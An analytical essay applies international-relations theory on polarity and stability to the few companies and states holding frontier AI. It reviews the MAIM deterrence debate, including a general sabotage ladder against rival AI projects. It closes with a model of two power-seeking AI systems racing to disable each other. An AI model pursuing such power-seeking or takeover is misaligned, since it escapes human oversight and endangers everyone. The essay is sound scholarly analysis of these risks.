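# Whether a few dominant holders of AI capability make the world more stable or less

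## Capability holders, polarity and stability: the basic ideas

A small number of organisations build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. If a handful of companies and two states hold the strongest AI, whether they fight, race or settle depends partly on how careful or reckless their leaders are. It may also depend on how many holders there are and how strong they are relative to one another. Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1960s about how much the distribution of power affects such outcomes, with armies and nuclear weapons in mind.

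A *capability holder* is a company or state that can build or command the most capable AI systems or ones nearly as capable. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. Its *host state* is the state whose law and physical power it operates under.

### Anarchy and polarity

In this field, *anarchy* means that no authority above states can make them obey, not that there is disorder. A company in San Francisco that believes a rival across town stole its code can sue, and officers of the court will enforce the judgment. If the US government believes that Chinese agents stole the same code, it can protest, retaliate or improve its security, but it can't turn to a higher authority to enforce a judgment against China. Each state therefore has to look after its own safety. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz built neorealism, or structural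 realism, on that condition. His theory is at the centre of this debate, and Waltz (2000) held that even nuclear weapons had not ended anarchy.

*Polarity* is the number of dominant powers in a system. Europe before 1914 had several and was multipolar. The Cold War system had two, the United States and the Soviet Union, and was bipolar. After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, most scholars called the world unipolar, meaning that one state had no equal. Unipolarity is weaker than empire, since the dominant power may still fail to get its way with most other states most of the time.

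The number of great powers matters because it changes where a state can look for security. A great power can always rely on its own efforts, but it can recruit an ally of its own rank only if there are at least three great powers. Waltz also argues that competition among many powers is harder to read because there are more uncertainties about who is stronger than whom. Arithmetic supports his view, since *n* powers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Two powers have one relationship to watch, three have three, and six have fifteen.

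Counting the great powers is not simple. Waltz (1993), in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, argued that a state's rank depends on its combination of population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military strength, political stability and political skill. The Soviet Union had a first-class military but a third-class economy, and its leaders came to see that it could not keep this up. By Waltz's standard, a lead in AI contributes to a state's rank, perhaps a lot, but does not make it a great power by itself.

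For AI, the number of dominant holders also depends on whether one counts states or companies. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Adam Segal calls the AI world bipolar, with the United States and China as the dominant states. He also describes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation, and the leading labs as geopolitical actors themselves. If one counts companies, the number rises to five or more. Segal adds that "middle powers", including the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states, hope to make the AI world multipolar by gaining an edge in something AI needs, such as chips, energy, data centres or talent. He doubts that they can if model development continues to require huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital.

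### Balancing, the security dilemma and second strikes

*Balancing* is offsetting a stronger power, either by building up one's own strength (internal balancing) or by finding allies (external balancing). Western European states balanced externally when they joined the United States in NATO. The United States balanced internally in the early 1960s, when it began what Waltz described as the largest peacetime build-up the world had seen, in both nuclear and conventional forces. It did this even though the nuclear balance already favoured it and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was trying to cut his conventional forces and make do with a minimal deterrent. The Soviet Union soon gave up that attempt and built up its own forces too. Through the rest of the Cold War each side quickly matched what the other did, and the United States nearly always went first.

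The same episode illustrates the *security dilemma*, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. American planners could regard more missiles as insurance, but to Moscow they looked like preparation for an attack, and the Soviet response then confirmed American fears. Waltz argued that in a world of two great powers, each focuses its fears on the other, distrusts its intentions and sees aggression even in defensive measures.

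The term "security dilemma" describes states that want only to be safe, but an arms race can also come from states that want superiority. History has examples of both. In the 1970s and 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of seeking military superiority, and in 1980, as Waltz pointed out, the Republicans promised to restore America's own. Neither an observer nor the rival can easily tell from the weapons alone which motive produced them, which is much of the reason the dilemma is hard to escape.

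*Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. If a surprise attack destroys all of a country's missile silos and bomber bases, the country can still destroy the attacker's cities with nuclear missiles from submarines at sea that the attacker cannot find. When both sides have this capability, neither gains anything by striking first, and a moderate lead in the number of warheads gives very little advantage.

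Waltz attributed the long peace between the great powers after 1945 to bipolarity and nuclear weapons. Because the two emerged within a few years of each other and lasted together throughout the Cold War, there was no long period of bipolarity without nuclear weapons for comparison. The Cold War alone therefore cannot show how much each contributed to the peace. Anyone who applies its lesson to AI has to say which of the two AI reproduces.

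### What makes an explanation structural

In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) argued that wars have recurred over the centuries whatever the institutions and ideologies of the states that fought them. Part of the cause should therefore be something that did not change along with rulers, creeds and constitutions. He was answering scepticism that a systematic theory of war is possible, since historians often explain wars by persons and accidents. Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the generation before Waltz, liked to cite Blaise Pascal's remark that a shorter nose on Cleopatra would have changed the history of the world, and to ask how anyone could make a system of that.

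A *structural explanation* derives outcomes from how power is distributed among the actors and leaves out their character and judgement. In Waltz's version, the structure consists of anarchy, which has lasted as long as there have been separate states, and the distribution of capabilities, which changes occasionally. All states have the same basic task of surviving, so the theory leaves out differences in their internal make-up. The main remaining variable is the number of great powers.

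Waltz took the model for this from economics. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he compared the international system to a market, which arises without design from firms that each pursue their own interest and then constrains all of them. A wheat farmer among thousands has to take the going price, a monopolist can set the price, and each of two or three large firms has to think about what the others will do before it moves. A manager who goes from one kind of market to another will behave differently without any change of personality.

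A textbook model, which goes back to the French economist Antoine-Augustin Cournot and not to Waltz, shows how much the number alone can do. Suppose that *n* identical firms sell the same good, that each unit costs *c* to make, and that demand falls in a straight line until, at a price *a*, nobody buys. Each firm chooses how much to produce so as to maximise its own profit, given what the others produce. The price then settles at

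*c* + (*a* − *c*)/(*n* + 1).

A single firm charges a mark-up of half the gap between *c* and *a*. The mark-up falls to a third of the gap with two firms and to a tenth with nine, even though the managers are equally greedy in all three cases.

Structure works "whatever the managers intend" in the sense that competition and imitation limit what their intentions can achieve. Waltz did not deny that managers, or presidents, have intentions. But a firm that pays double wages out of kindness will lose customers to cheaper rivals and may close, and firms copy whatever keeps the successful ones in business. Both processes take time and require rivals strong enough to punish a mistake. The market analogy therefore seems weakest for a very dominant actor, which can indulge its preferences for years before rivals make it suffer for them. For the same reason, a structural theory gives less guidance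 about what a single AI leader would do than about what two close rivals would do.

Waltz offered the two superpowers as a test of this kind of explanation. They occupied similar positions, so by his theory they should have behaved alike despite opposite ideologies, and he argued that they did, more than most Americans noticed. Their military doctrines converged, and both intervened abroad to protect friendly governments, the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. He cited a count by Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan according to which the United States used its armed forces to influence other states' affairs about twice as often as the Soviet Union did in the three decades after 1946. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two states in one period, and the theory's author chose it. The count also weakens his case a little, because it suggests that the two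 states used force at rather different rates even though they used it in similar ways.

Waltz himself did not think that structure explains everything. In the same article, he wrote that changes of structure begin inside states, and that internal and structural causes then interact. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, for example, were partly a response to outside pressure and partly a Soviet decision. Later scholars have gone further. In a 2012 exchange published by the International Security Studies Forum (ISSF), William Wohlforth, a political scientist who specialises in unipolarity, wrote that his field had moved on from models that deduce a single outcome from anarchy and the distribution of capabilities. He noted that most work now looked at how polarity combines with other variables. This is a good reason to read the structural claims about AI as describing pressures and tendencies that other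 causes can offset.

### Two meanings of stability

A "stable" distribution of power can mean one that will last (*durability*) or one in which the major powers will avoid war with one another (*peace*). A distribution can have one of these properties without the other, and much of the confusion in the older literature comes from writers who shifted between the two meanings.

Waltz was one of them, by his own account. In 1964 he published an essay called "The Stability of a Bipolar World", in which he predicted that the two-power system would last to the end of the century. In the same essay he followed the common habit of putting major wars down to the instability of the system in which they break out, so that "stable" covered both the system's survival and its peacefulness. By *Theory of International Politics* he had narrowed the word. There a system is stable as long as it remains anarchic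 and the number of its principal powers does not change in a way that matters, which is a definition of durability. The narrower definition did not stick with his readers, many of whom went on citing the book for the view that two-power systems are less likely to fall into major war. (Waltz did believe that as well, but it is a separate claim.)

In 1993 Waltz explicitly separated the two senses of stability, and in a footnote he called his 1964 usage a mistake he had been correcting ever since. He now reasoned that a system that survives a great war intact has proved stable, however bloody the war. The multipolar world was prone to war but highly stable. It lasted for more than three hundred years, during which twelve states were great powers at one time or another. Seven great powers entered the Second World War, and two were left at the end. The bipolar world that followed was peaceful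 but did not last nearly as long. In Waltz's mature view, then, bipolarity is more peaceful but less durable, which is nearly the opposite of what the title of his 1964 essay suggests to a reader who takes "stability" to mean endurance.

The debate over American dominance after the Cold War ran into the same ambiguity. *Unrest Assured* (Monteiro, 2011) recounts that the prevailing view through the 1990s was that unipolarity would soon end, and that those who held this view took little or no interest in whether it was peaceful. *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth, 1999) then argued that unipolarity was both durable and peaceful. These claims need separate evidence, because showing that no state can catch up with the leader does not show that the leader, or the states below it, will refrain from war.

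With AI, the distinction between durability and peace has practical consequences. The top position could pass from one developer to another every few months while the governments concerned remain on decent terms. That arrangement would be fairly peaceful but would have almost no durability. Alternatively, a single holder could keep a secure lead for twenty years while its rivals try throughout to sabotage its data centres. Someone who recommends a distribution because it is "stable" may mean either that it is peaceful or that it will last.

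### From states to companies

Waltz made his theory for states, and whether it applies to companies is disputed. Although he drew on how firms compete in a market, he noted that laws forbid firms to destroy each other's factories, and that the comparison holds only as far as actors must fend for themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic share a legal system, with courts and police above them both. Neither has a population, a territory or an army, so both would score poorly on Waltz's criteria for a great power. A company can also go bankrupt or be sold without anyone dying, so its managers may fear defeat less than a government does.

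On the other side, Segal cites the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who sees large technology companies as exercising a form of sovereignty over digital space, and notes that the leading labs understand what they are building better than their regulators do. If that gives companies real freedom from their host states, they begin to look like what the theory calls units. Otherwise, they are better understood as part of the strength of the United States and China, as arms manufacturers were part of the strength of earlier powers. This classification determines whether the AI world has two poles or several, and therefore which predictions apply to it.

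Writers on international relations and on advanced AI have defended five answers to the question of what distribution does to order:

- Two evenly matched holders are stable, because each has only one serious rival to watch and answers that rival's gains promptly.
- One dominant holder is stable, because nobody else has a realistic hope of winning a contest against it.
- Many holders are safer than few, because rivals on one issue are partners on another and no single enemy absorbs all of anyone's attention.
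- A few holders are unstable because leads shift, and a holder that expects to fall behind has a reason to act while it still can.
- Conduct matters more than distribution, because the same number of holders can produce war or peace depending on what governments and developers choose to do.

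## The case that two evenly matched holders keep each other in check

Waltz argued in "The Stability of a Bipolar World" (1964) that the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union was helping to keep them out of a nuclear war, even though the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to one two years earlier. He developed the case in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) and restated it in 1988. More recently, three writers on AI have proposed something similar for states competing to build the most capable systems, with sabotage in place of the arms build-up.

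### Waltz's argument

When there are only two great powers, each knows that the other is its main enemy. With five, each has four possible enemies, who are also its possible allies, and its leaders can misjudge which is which. Waltz argued in the 1964 essay that a world of two powers has no peripheries, meaning that neither power can treat any place as too remote to matter, and he compared two crises to show the difference. In 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, could speak of Czechoslovakia as a faraway country whose people the British knew nothing about. Americans knew just as little about Koreans when North Korea invaded South Korea in 1950, but President Harry Truman could not say the same of Korea, because any ground the communist side gained counted as a Soviet gain.

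Each side therefore watches the other closely and responds quickly to its gains. When communist guerrillas fought in Greece after the Second World War, the United States responded with the Truman Doctrine, a promise of aid to governments under such pressure. When Moscow tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, Washington responded with the Marshall Plan and the Atlantic alliance. Moscow responded with organisations of its own, including the Warsaw Pact. The Western plan for a West German government led to the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Waltz found these crises reassuring because a crisis occurs when one state resists a change that another is trying to make. If two states have clashing interests but no crises, one of them may be giving way. The rivalry also spread into economic growth, technology and propaganda, which left fewer neglected fields where one side could build up a lead.

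When there are only two great powers, neither can rely on another state to resist the other. With more than two, a threatened state may hold back in the hope that another will take on the burden of stopping the aggressor, which political scientists call *buck-passing*. Before both world wars, German leaders could hope that their opponents would not unite in time. Soviet leaders had no such hope, because their main opponent was a single state, the United States, which knew that no other state could resist them in its place.

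Finally, each of the two relies mainly on its own strength, so allies cannot drag it into war. In 1914 Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary, because its partner's collapse would have left it alone in the middle of Europe, and Russia could not let France be beaten. The partners were too close in strength for any of them to restrain the others. When Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956 without American consent, the United States refused to support them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. It could do this because its own security did not depend on theirs. Even larger defections during the Cold War, such as China's break with the Soviet Union and France's departure from NATO's military command, barely changed the balance between the superpowers.

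Waltz acknowledged that this vigilance can lead two powers to overreact, whereas the typical danger among many powers is miscalculation, where states respond too late or misjudge who will fight. He thought miscalculation was worse because it allows a threat to grow until only a great war can stop it, while overreaction at worst wastes money on unnecessary arms and perhaps leads to limited wars. The "limited" wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions of people, so overreaction is the lesser danger only in comparison with the world wars. Waltz also expected two rivals to correct themselves, since each can clearly see how a reckless move would hurt it. Nuclear weapons may account for much of that caution.

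### Mearsheimer's version

Waltz's argument depends on the number of great powers. John Mearsheimer, another American structural realist, gave more weight to whether they are evenly matched. Writing in 1990, he attributed Europe's long peace to the bipolar division of military power on the continent, the rough equality between the two sides, and their large nuclear arsenals. He thought inequality makes war more likely because a much stronger state is hard to deter. Even when several powers are equal, two of them can join against a third and quickly outmatch it, which can't happen when there are only two.

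In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer added that two great powers feel less fear than several do. They balance against each other promptly because there is no third great power to pass the buck to, and mostly by building up their own forces, which he considered more dependable than alliances. But he was more pessimistic than Waltz about what great powers want. He expected them to seize chances to gain power when they had little to lose by it, so on his account the balance holds mainly because each side blocks the other, rather than because either has moderate aims.

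Mearsheimer used this reasoning in 1990 to forecast that major crises and wars in Europe would become markedly more likely than in the previous 45 years if the superpowers withdrew. The forecast has not been properly tested, because it assumed that American forces would leave Europe and they stayed. The wars in Yugoslavia and Ukraine fit its pessimism, but the lack of any military rivalry between Germany, France and Britain does not.

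Mearsheimer's argument for balanced bipolarity also does not carry over directly to the United States and China. According to India's World, a foreign-affairs magazine, he classes the years from 1945 to 1991 as bipolar but those from 2017 to 2026 as a new multipolarity. There may still be two dominant states if one counts only the makers of the most capable AI.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

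The best-known attempt to apply this kind of reasoning to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). It argues that states will sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI, so the threat of sabotage can deter the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which both superpowers had second-strike capability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was head of the data company Scale AI at the time.

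Their reasoning begins with *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might develop weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. They call this complete dominance a *strategic monopoly*. A state that tries for one could lose control of its AI, which would endanger every other state, or keep control and have the others at its mercy. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project without knowing which will happen.

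Hendrycks and colleagues think the most plausible route to such a lead is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research without humans and design their own successors. They imagine ten thousand copies of a system that works at a hundred times human pace. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a six-month lead at the start could be worth about five years of progress at the old pace. They therefore think a rival can take little comfort from a small gap today.

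The rival has a range of ways to interfere, which the paper arranges as an escalation ladder:

1. Espionage, to find out what the project is doing and where it is vulnerable.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with training data, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) or chips, so that the finished system disappoints and nobody is sure why.
3. Overt cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants.
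4. Physical strikes on data centres or their power supply.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the lower rungs will usually be enough. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, as a model for covert sabotage. They also argue that no defence would be adequate. Data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Building them deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies would still get in. They conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, whether or not anyone has agreed to it.

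"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states must work to keep this deterrence stable. It says each side should make clear which activities would lead it to escalate and what it would do at each step, so that the other does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. States should refrain from fortifying their data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. The paper also recommends that they build the centres far from cities, improve their cyberweapons so that they rely less on physical attacks, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes. Rivals should be able to verify that an ordinary commercial data centre isn't being used for a secret bid for dominance. For this the paper suggests inspections by AI systems that would report only whether a site complies, without revealing the owner's secrets,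 and perhaps joint off-switches in the longer run.

Hendrycks and colleagues want the MAIM standoff to buy time and give states a motive to accept verification. They do not expect it to last for decades.

### Where MAIM follows Waltz and where it departs from him

MAIM keeps much of Waltz's theory. It assumes that states in anarchy must protect themselves, watch their strongest rival closely, and react before an advantage becomes decisive. It does not require the two sides to trust each other. Stealing a rival's model is perhaps the response Waltz would recognise most easily, because it restores equality without destroying anything. A commenter on an online critique of MAIM, apparently one of the paper's authors, counts theft as a kind of sabotage for this reason, and adds that the incentive to attack would weaken if both sides were confident that the gap would stay small.

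MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence mainly in that it is meant to prevent an AI project rather than an attack. Under nuclear deterrence, a state may build and keep missiles, and it faces retaliation only if it uses them. MAIM punishes a state for becoming stronger, before it has attacked anyone. It also relies on each state weakening its rival, whereas the Cold War superpowers balanced each other mainly by building up their own forces.

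This change undercuts Waltz's case for preferring overreaction. A state that overestimates its rival and buys too many missiles wastes money, but one that overestimates a rival's AI project and destroys a data centre commits an act of war against a nuclear power that was doing nothing unusual. A state that reacts too slowly may fall permanently behind. Since both errors can be disastrous, Waltz's ranking of the two dangers no longer gives much guidance.

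MAIM also differs from MAD in that it works only if each side can destroy the other's project, whereas MAD holds because neither side can destroy the other's ability to retaliate. Under MAIM, what stops a state from crippling its rival's project and continuing its own is presumably the rival's ability to do the same in return. That ability would probably survive the first attack, because cyber units, spies and missiles are not housed in the data centres being attacked. But this makes MAIM depend on retaliation, which its defenders say it does not need.

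MAIM also doesn't require exactly two powers. It is part of a wider plan called the "Multipolar Strategy", in which a project is expected to be disabled if *any* rival judges it too dangerous. But the number of rivals still matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each rival independently has a 5 per cent chance in a given year of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance. The chance of at least one false alarm that year is then 5 per cent with one rival and 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, with five. Five rivals might also each wait for another to take the risk of attacking a real bid, which is buck-passing again. For both reasons, Waltz's preference for two powers seems to apply to sabotage too.

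Waltz thought the Cold War balance also benefited from the United States and the Soviet Union having little to do with each other economically, since this gave them fewer things to quarrel about. The AI industries of the United States and China are much more entangled. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI chip production and US-China tensions both centre on Taiwan, and that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most US AI companies.

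### Can rivals see what they are supposed to stop?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) accepts much of the reasoning behind MAIM but criticizes its reliance on surveillance. Chips, computing power and data centres are fairly easy to count, but they may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American developers and officials with its R1 model, which it had built for much less money than comparable US models, partly through better algorithms, which satellites cannot photograph. The essay adds that dozens of sites in several countries may be contributing to the work, and that spies who check on a rival's progress are also well placed to steal the rival's work.

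Each government could overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, or it might miss a new model design that matters far more. Pressure to act quickly makes this worse, because if each government believes the other will attack once it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack first. This resembles the fear of falling behind that is central to theories of preventive war.

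Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the same centre, replied in September 2025 with *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They agreed that poor visibility and sudden advances raise the odds of conflict, but said that the race for superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM. Their proposals for inspection and agreed escalation ladders would reduce the dangers. In arguing that projects are easy to sabotage, they also said that lax security at most companies leaves the companies' information open to well-resourced states.

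Rivals would be suspicious of each other even without MAIM, but MAIM requires better intelligence than ordinary balancing does. A government that plans only to improve its own AI needs only a rough idea of its rival's AI, while one that plans to destroy a project before completion needs to know what the project is and how far it has got. Inspections would help a lot, but they are the part of MAIM that the United States and China would find hardest to agree on.

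### Where is the red line?

The critique that drew the comment mentioned above, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, lists seven things that made nuclear deterrence effective and argues that MAIM lacks, or may lack, most of them. The first is a clear line. Nobody mistakes a nuclear strike for something else, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step might look worth a war. A state could therefore gain a large advantage through a series of small advances, a problem known as "salami slicing".

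Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the original paper does draw a line at the intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human direction. They argue that a rival would clearly be justified in disrupting this. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Courts also apply inexact standards such as "reasonable". Governments could begin with vague warnings and make them more precise through talks. If the talks failed, a mild act of sabotage would show where the line was.

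David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, objected to the same line for a different reason. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he argued that a recursion could take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If those projections are wrong, transparency measures would let states draw the line earlier, with a wider margin.

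The recursion is a better candidate than a general threshold such as "human-level AI", a kind of line that Hendrycks and Khoja themselves dismiss as empty. But it is still partly open to the slicing problem. A company can hand over its research to AI a little at a time while a few humans still approve the results, and outsiders would have to decide when that approval had become a formality. The power-grid example doesn't settle this. A blackout is sudden and public, so vague warnings about it can still work, while the automation of research is gradual and happens inside a company. There are also many reasons besides such warnings why nobody has blacked out the United States.

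### Would sabotage stop the project or only delay it?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would work reliably. Owners can rebuild data centres or move training to other facilities. They may also learn to spread training over many smaller sites, or put military projects underground. Nobody knows what a sabotage campaign against a large AI programme would accomplish, whereas a nuclear warhead that reaches a city destroys it.

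A related objection applies even if sabotage works. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, argued that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, since it loses the programme either way, so it might as well carry on and hope for the best. Abecassis similarly thought that sabotage would do too little harm to a determined state to deter it. (Both objections appear here as Hendrycks and Khoja present them.) On this view MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, which works by making the attempt seem futile, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens a loss far greater than the prize.

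Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. The threat would push a racing state away from the riskiest methods, above all recursion, and force it to spend money on fortification that could have gone to research. A state that fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate would also reveal its intentions, and its rivals could then consider harsher measures. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that in practice no state expecting such a response would pursue dominance at any cost.

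This is a fairly convincing defence of sabotage as a delaying tactic, and delay was always the paper's main aim, but it is less convincing on deterrence. The punishment that would outweigh the prize now comes from the "harsher measures" at the top of the ladder, so deterrence depends on whether rivals believe a state would take them. Treating fortification as proof of bad intentions also risks a security dilemma. A government may protect a data centre because it fears an attack, and under MAIM that fear is reasonable. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend tighter security against terrorists and disloyal insiders, which a rival may find hard to distinguish from security against itself.

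### Would sabotage lead to war?

The remaining objection is that a state might be too afraid of retaliation to sabotage a rival's AI project. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might accept some risk of American domination rather than risk that response. The United States could make them more reluctant to attack by protecting its projects and promising massive retaliation in advance, which Wildeford and Delaney describe as risky but not obviously riskier than a poorly coordinated version of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They also observe that people currently regard training an AI model as normal business but a missile strike on a data centre as outrageous.

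A rough inequality, which none of these authors uses, shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project would really bring it dominance, *s* the chance that sabotage would stop it, and *q* the chance that sabotage would start a war. If *D* is the loss from being dominated and *W* the loss from war, sabotage is worth the risk when

*p* × *s* × *D* > *q* × *W*.

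If leaders think domination and war equally bad, and see a 40 per cent chance that a rival's AI project would let it dominate them and a 50 per cent chance that sabotage would stop the project, sabotage makes sense only if the risk of it starting a war is below 20 per cent. Wildeford and Delaney think the chances of domination and of successful sabotage may both be low. They note that no large jump in capabilities occurred between 2022 and 2025, when China stayed about six months behind, and that China could probably steal a leading model if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would make domination likely. Leaders can't easily avoid the risk of war by choosing a milder attack, because a quiet cyberattack is less likely than a missile strike to start a war but also less likely to stop the project.

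Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe the bid for total dominance, and that sabotage is self-defence. They expect attitudes to change once governments understand the stakes, as attitudes did towards nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They compare MAIM to US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force.

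The Iranian example shows that states do sabotage dangerous projects, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The two early Cold War cases in *Superintelligence Strategy* are closer to a contest between great powers, and in both the United States held back. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Both countries went on to build their arsenals, although at the time neither could have retaliated on anything like the scale that China could today.

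## The case that one dominant holder keeps order

Two evenly matched rivals keep the peace only while each can hurt the other and neither badly misjudges what the other is doing. If one holder is so far ahead that nobody tries to catch up, there is no contest to misjudge. William Wohlforth made this argument about the United States in 1999, and writers on AI have since applied versions of it to an alliance of states and to a single AI system.

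### Wohlforth's argument

Wohlforth argued that the Soviet collapse removed two of the usual causes of great-power war, because no other state took the Soviet Union's place.

American dominance after 1991 reduced rivalry for first place, because no government could plan on defeating the United States in a war or outlasting it in a long competition, and trying would only attract its hostility. It also reduced rivalry among lesser powers. In a world of several great powers, Japan would have to match China's arsenal by itself. If a dominant state protects Japan, Japan can spend less on arms and China has less to fear from it. When two lesser powers quarrel, both can work out who will win once the United States takes a side, so both have a reason to settle.

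Wohlforth also expected American dominance to last. Nineteenth-century Britain led in industry and at sea but never had an army to match those on the Continent, whereas the United States led in economic, military and technological strength. Geography also helped, because a state in Europe or Asia that armed itself to match the United States would frighten its neighbours long before it frightened Washington, and they would resist it first.

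The case for a single dominant holder depends on what that holder does. Wohlforth named American withdrawal as the main threat to the system. Wohlforth (2012) also conceded that the distribution of power does not fully explain peace among the major powers, because the United States had to choose to provide security in important regions.

The argument works for AI only if rivals can see the lead and have no hope of closing it soon. Rivals can count American aircraft carriers, and a comparable fleet takes decades to build. But a government that is a year behind in AI may not know it, or may think a single theft would let it catch up. In either case it will probably keep competing.

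### Why other states might accept a leader

The American political scientist Robert Gilpin gave the leader a more active role. According to *hegemonic stability theory*, which he developed in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), a dominant state supplies international order as a government supplies roads. It writes rules on trade, territory and money that serve its own interests, and it pays to enforce them because it gains the most from them. Other states go along because they also benefit from safe sea lanes and a stable currency, and because they remember that the dominant state won the last great war. The order decays as enforcement costs rise and rivals catch up. An AI leader could similarly supply safety standards, defences against AI-assisted attacks and access to its models, and it would also decide whom to exclude.

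In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry (1998) argued that America's alliances outlasted the Soviet threat that brought them together because the United States had restrained itself. A state that wins a great war can dominate the others, withdraw, or tie itself to them through institutions that limit what it may do. If it accepts such limits, weaker states have less to fear and are more willing to cooperate, so its leadership takes less effort and can continue after its power has peaked.

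Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, objected that Ikenberry's explanation depends on the character of American leadership rather than on the existence of a single great power, since the same institutions operated throughout the Cold War. He seems right, which means Ikenberry's argument partly supports the view that conduct matters more than how power is distributed.

### The singleton and the safety margin

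In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case of dominance. He defined a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

The argument for a singleton is that many disasters come from separate actors each doing what is sensible for itself. Two states arm because each sees the other arming. Developers skimp on safety because a careful one would lose the race. Over much longer periods, competition might favour those who spend everything on growth over those who also spend on things people value. A singleton could stop such contests, because nobody outside it could win by breaking the rules. Bostrom did not claim that a singleton would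 be good, and a bad one would have no rival to correct it and might last indefinitely.

A singleton would differ in kind from the United States after 1991, which other nuclear powers could still deter. Monteiro notes that his theory of unipolarity would no longer apply if one state controlled how all the others behaved abroad. We could then predict little from the record of American dominance.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more limited case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and produce superintelligence soon afterwards. He thought this would bring an overwhelming military advantage, though whether it could overcome a nuclear deterrent is disputed. He wanted the United States and its democratic allies to be one or two years ahead of China when superintelligence arrived. With a lead of only one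 or two months, any pause to check whether a new system obeys its operators could lose them the race, but with a two-year lead they could spend six months on the problem and still be ahead.

Aschenbrenner also hoped the American lead would end the race. Once China's leaders saw that they could not win, the United States could offer them a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to use superintelligence against them. In return, they would give up their own project and accept safety rules. Until the lead was secure, however, China's leaders would have good reason to interfere.

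A lead provides a safety margin only if whoever holds it can choose to slow down. If three American companies are within weeks of one another, a two-year American lead over China does not give any of them that choice, because the other two would overtake a company that slowed down. Aschenbrenner's answer was a government-led project, which he expected by 2027 or 2028. He also wanted far tighter security, since a thief who copied the model would wipe out the lead.

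### Would superintelligence have one winner or several?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this the *polarity problem*. Bostrom thought there would probably be a single winner if the step from human-level AI to superintelligence took only days or weeks, because the leading project could finish before the next one started. The economist Robin Hanson has long replied that progress comes from many small improvements that spread through the economy, so no single project gets far ahead.

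Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest between two autonomous AI systems that seek power. The second system lags some time behind the first. The first needs time to prepare an attack that would permanently disable the second, and the second needs time to prepare a defence. A single winner emerges if

*attack time* < *lag* + *defence time*.

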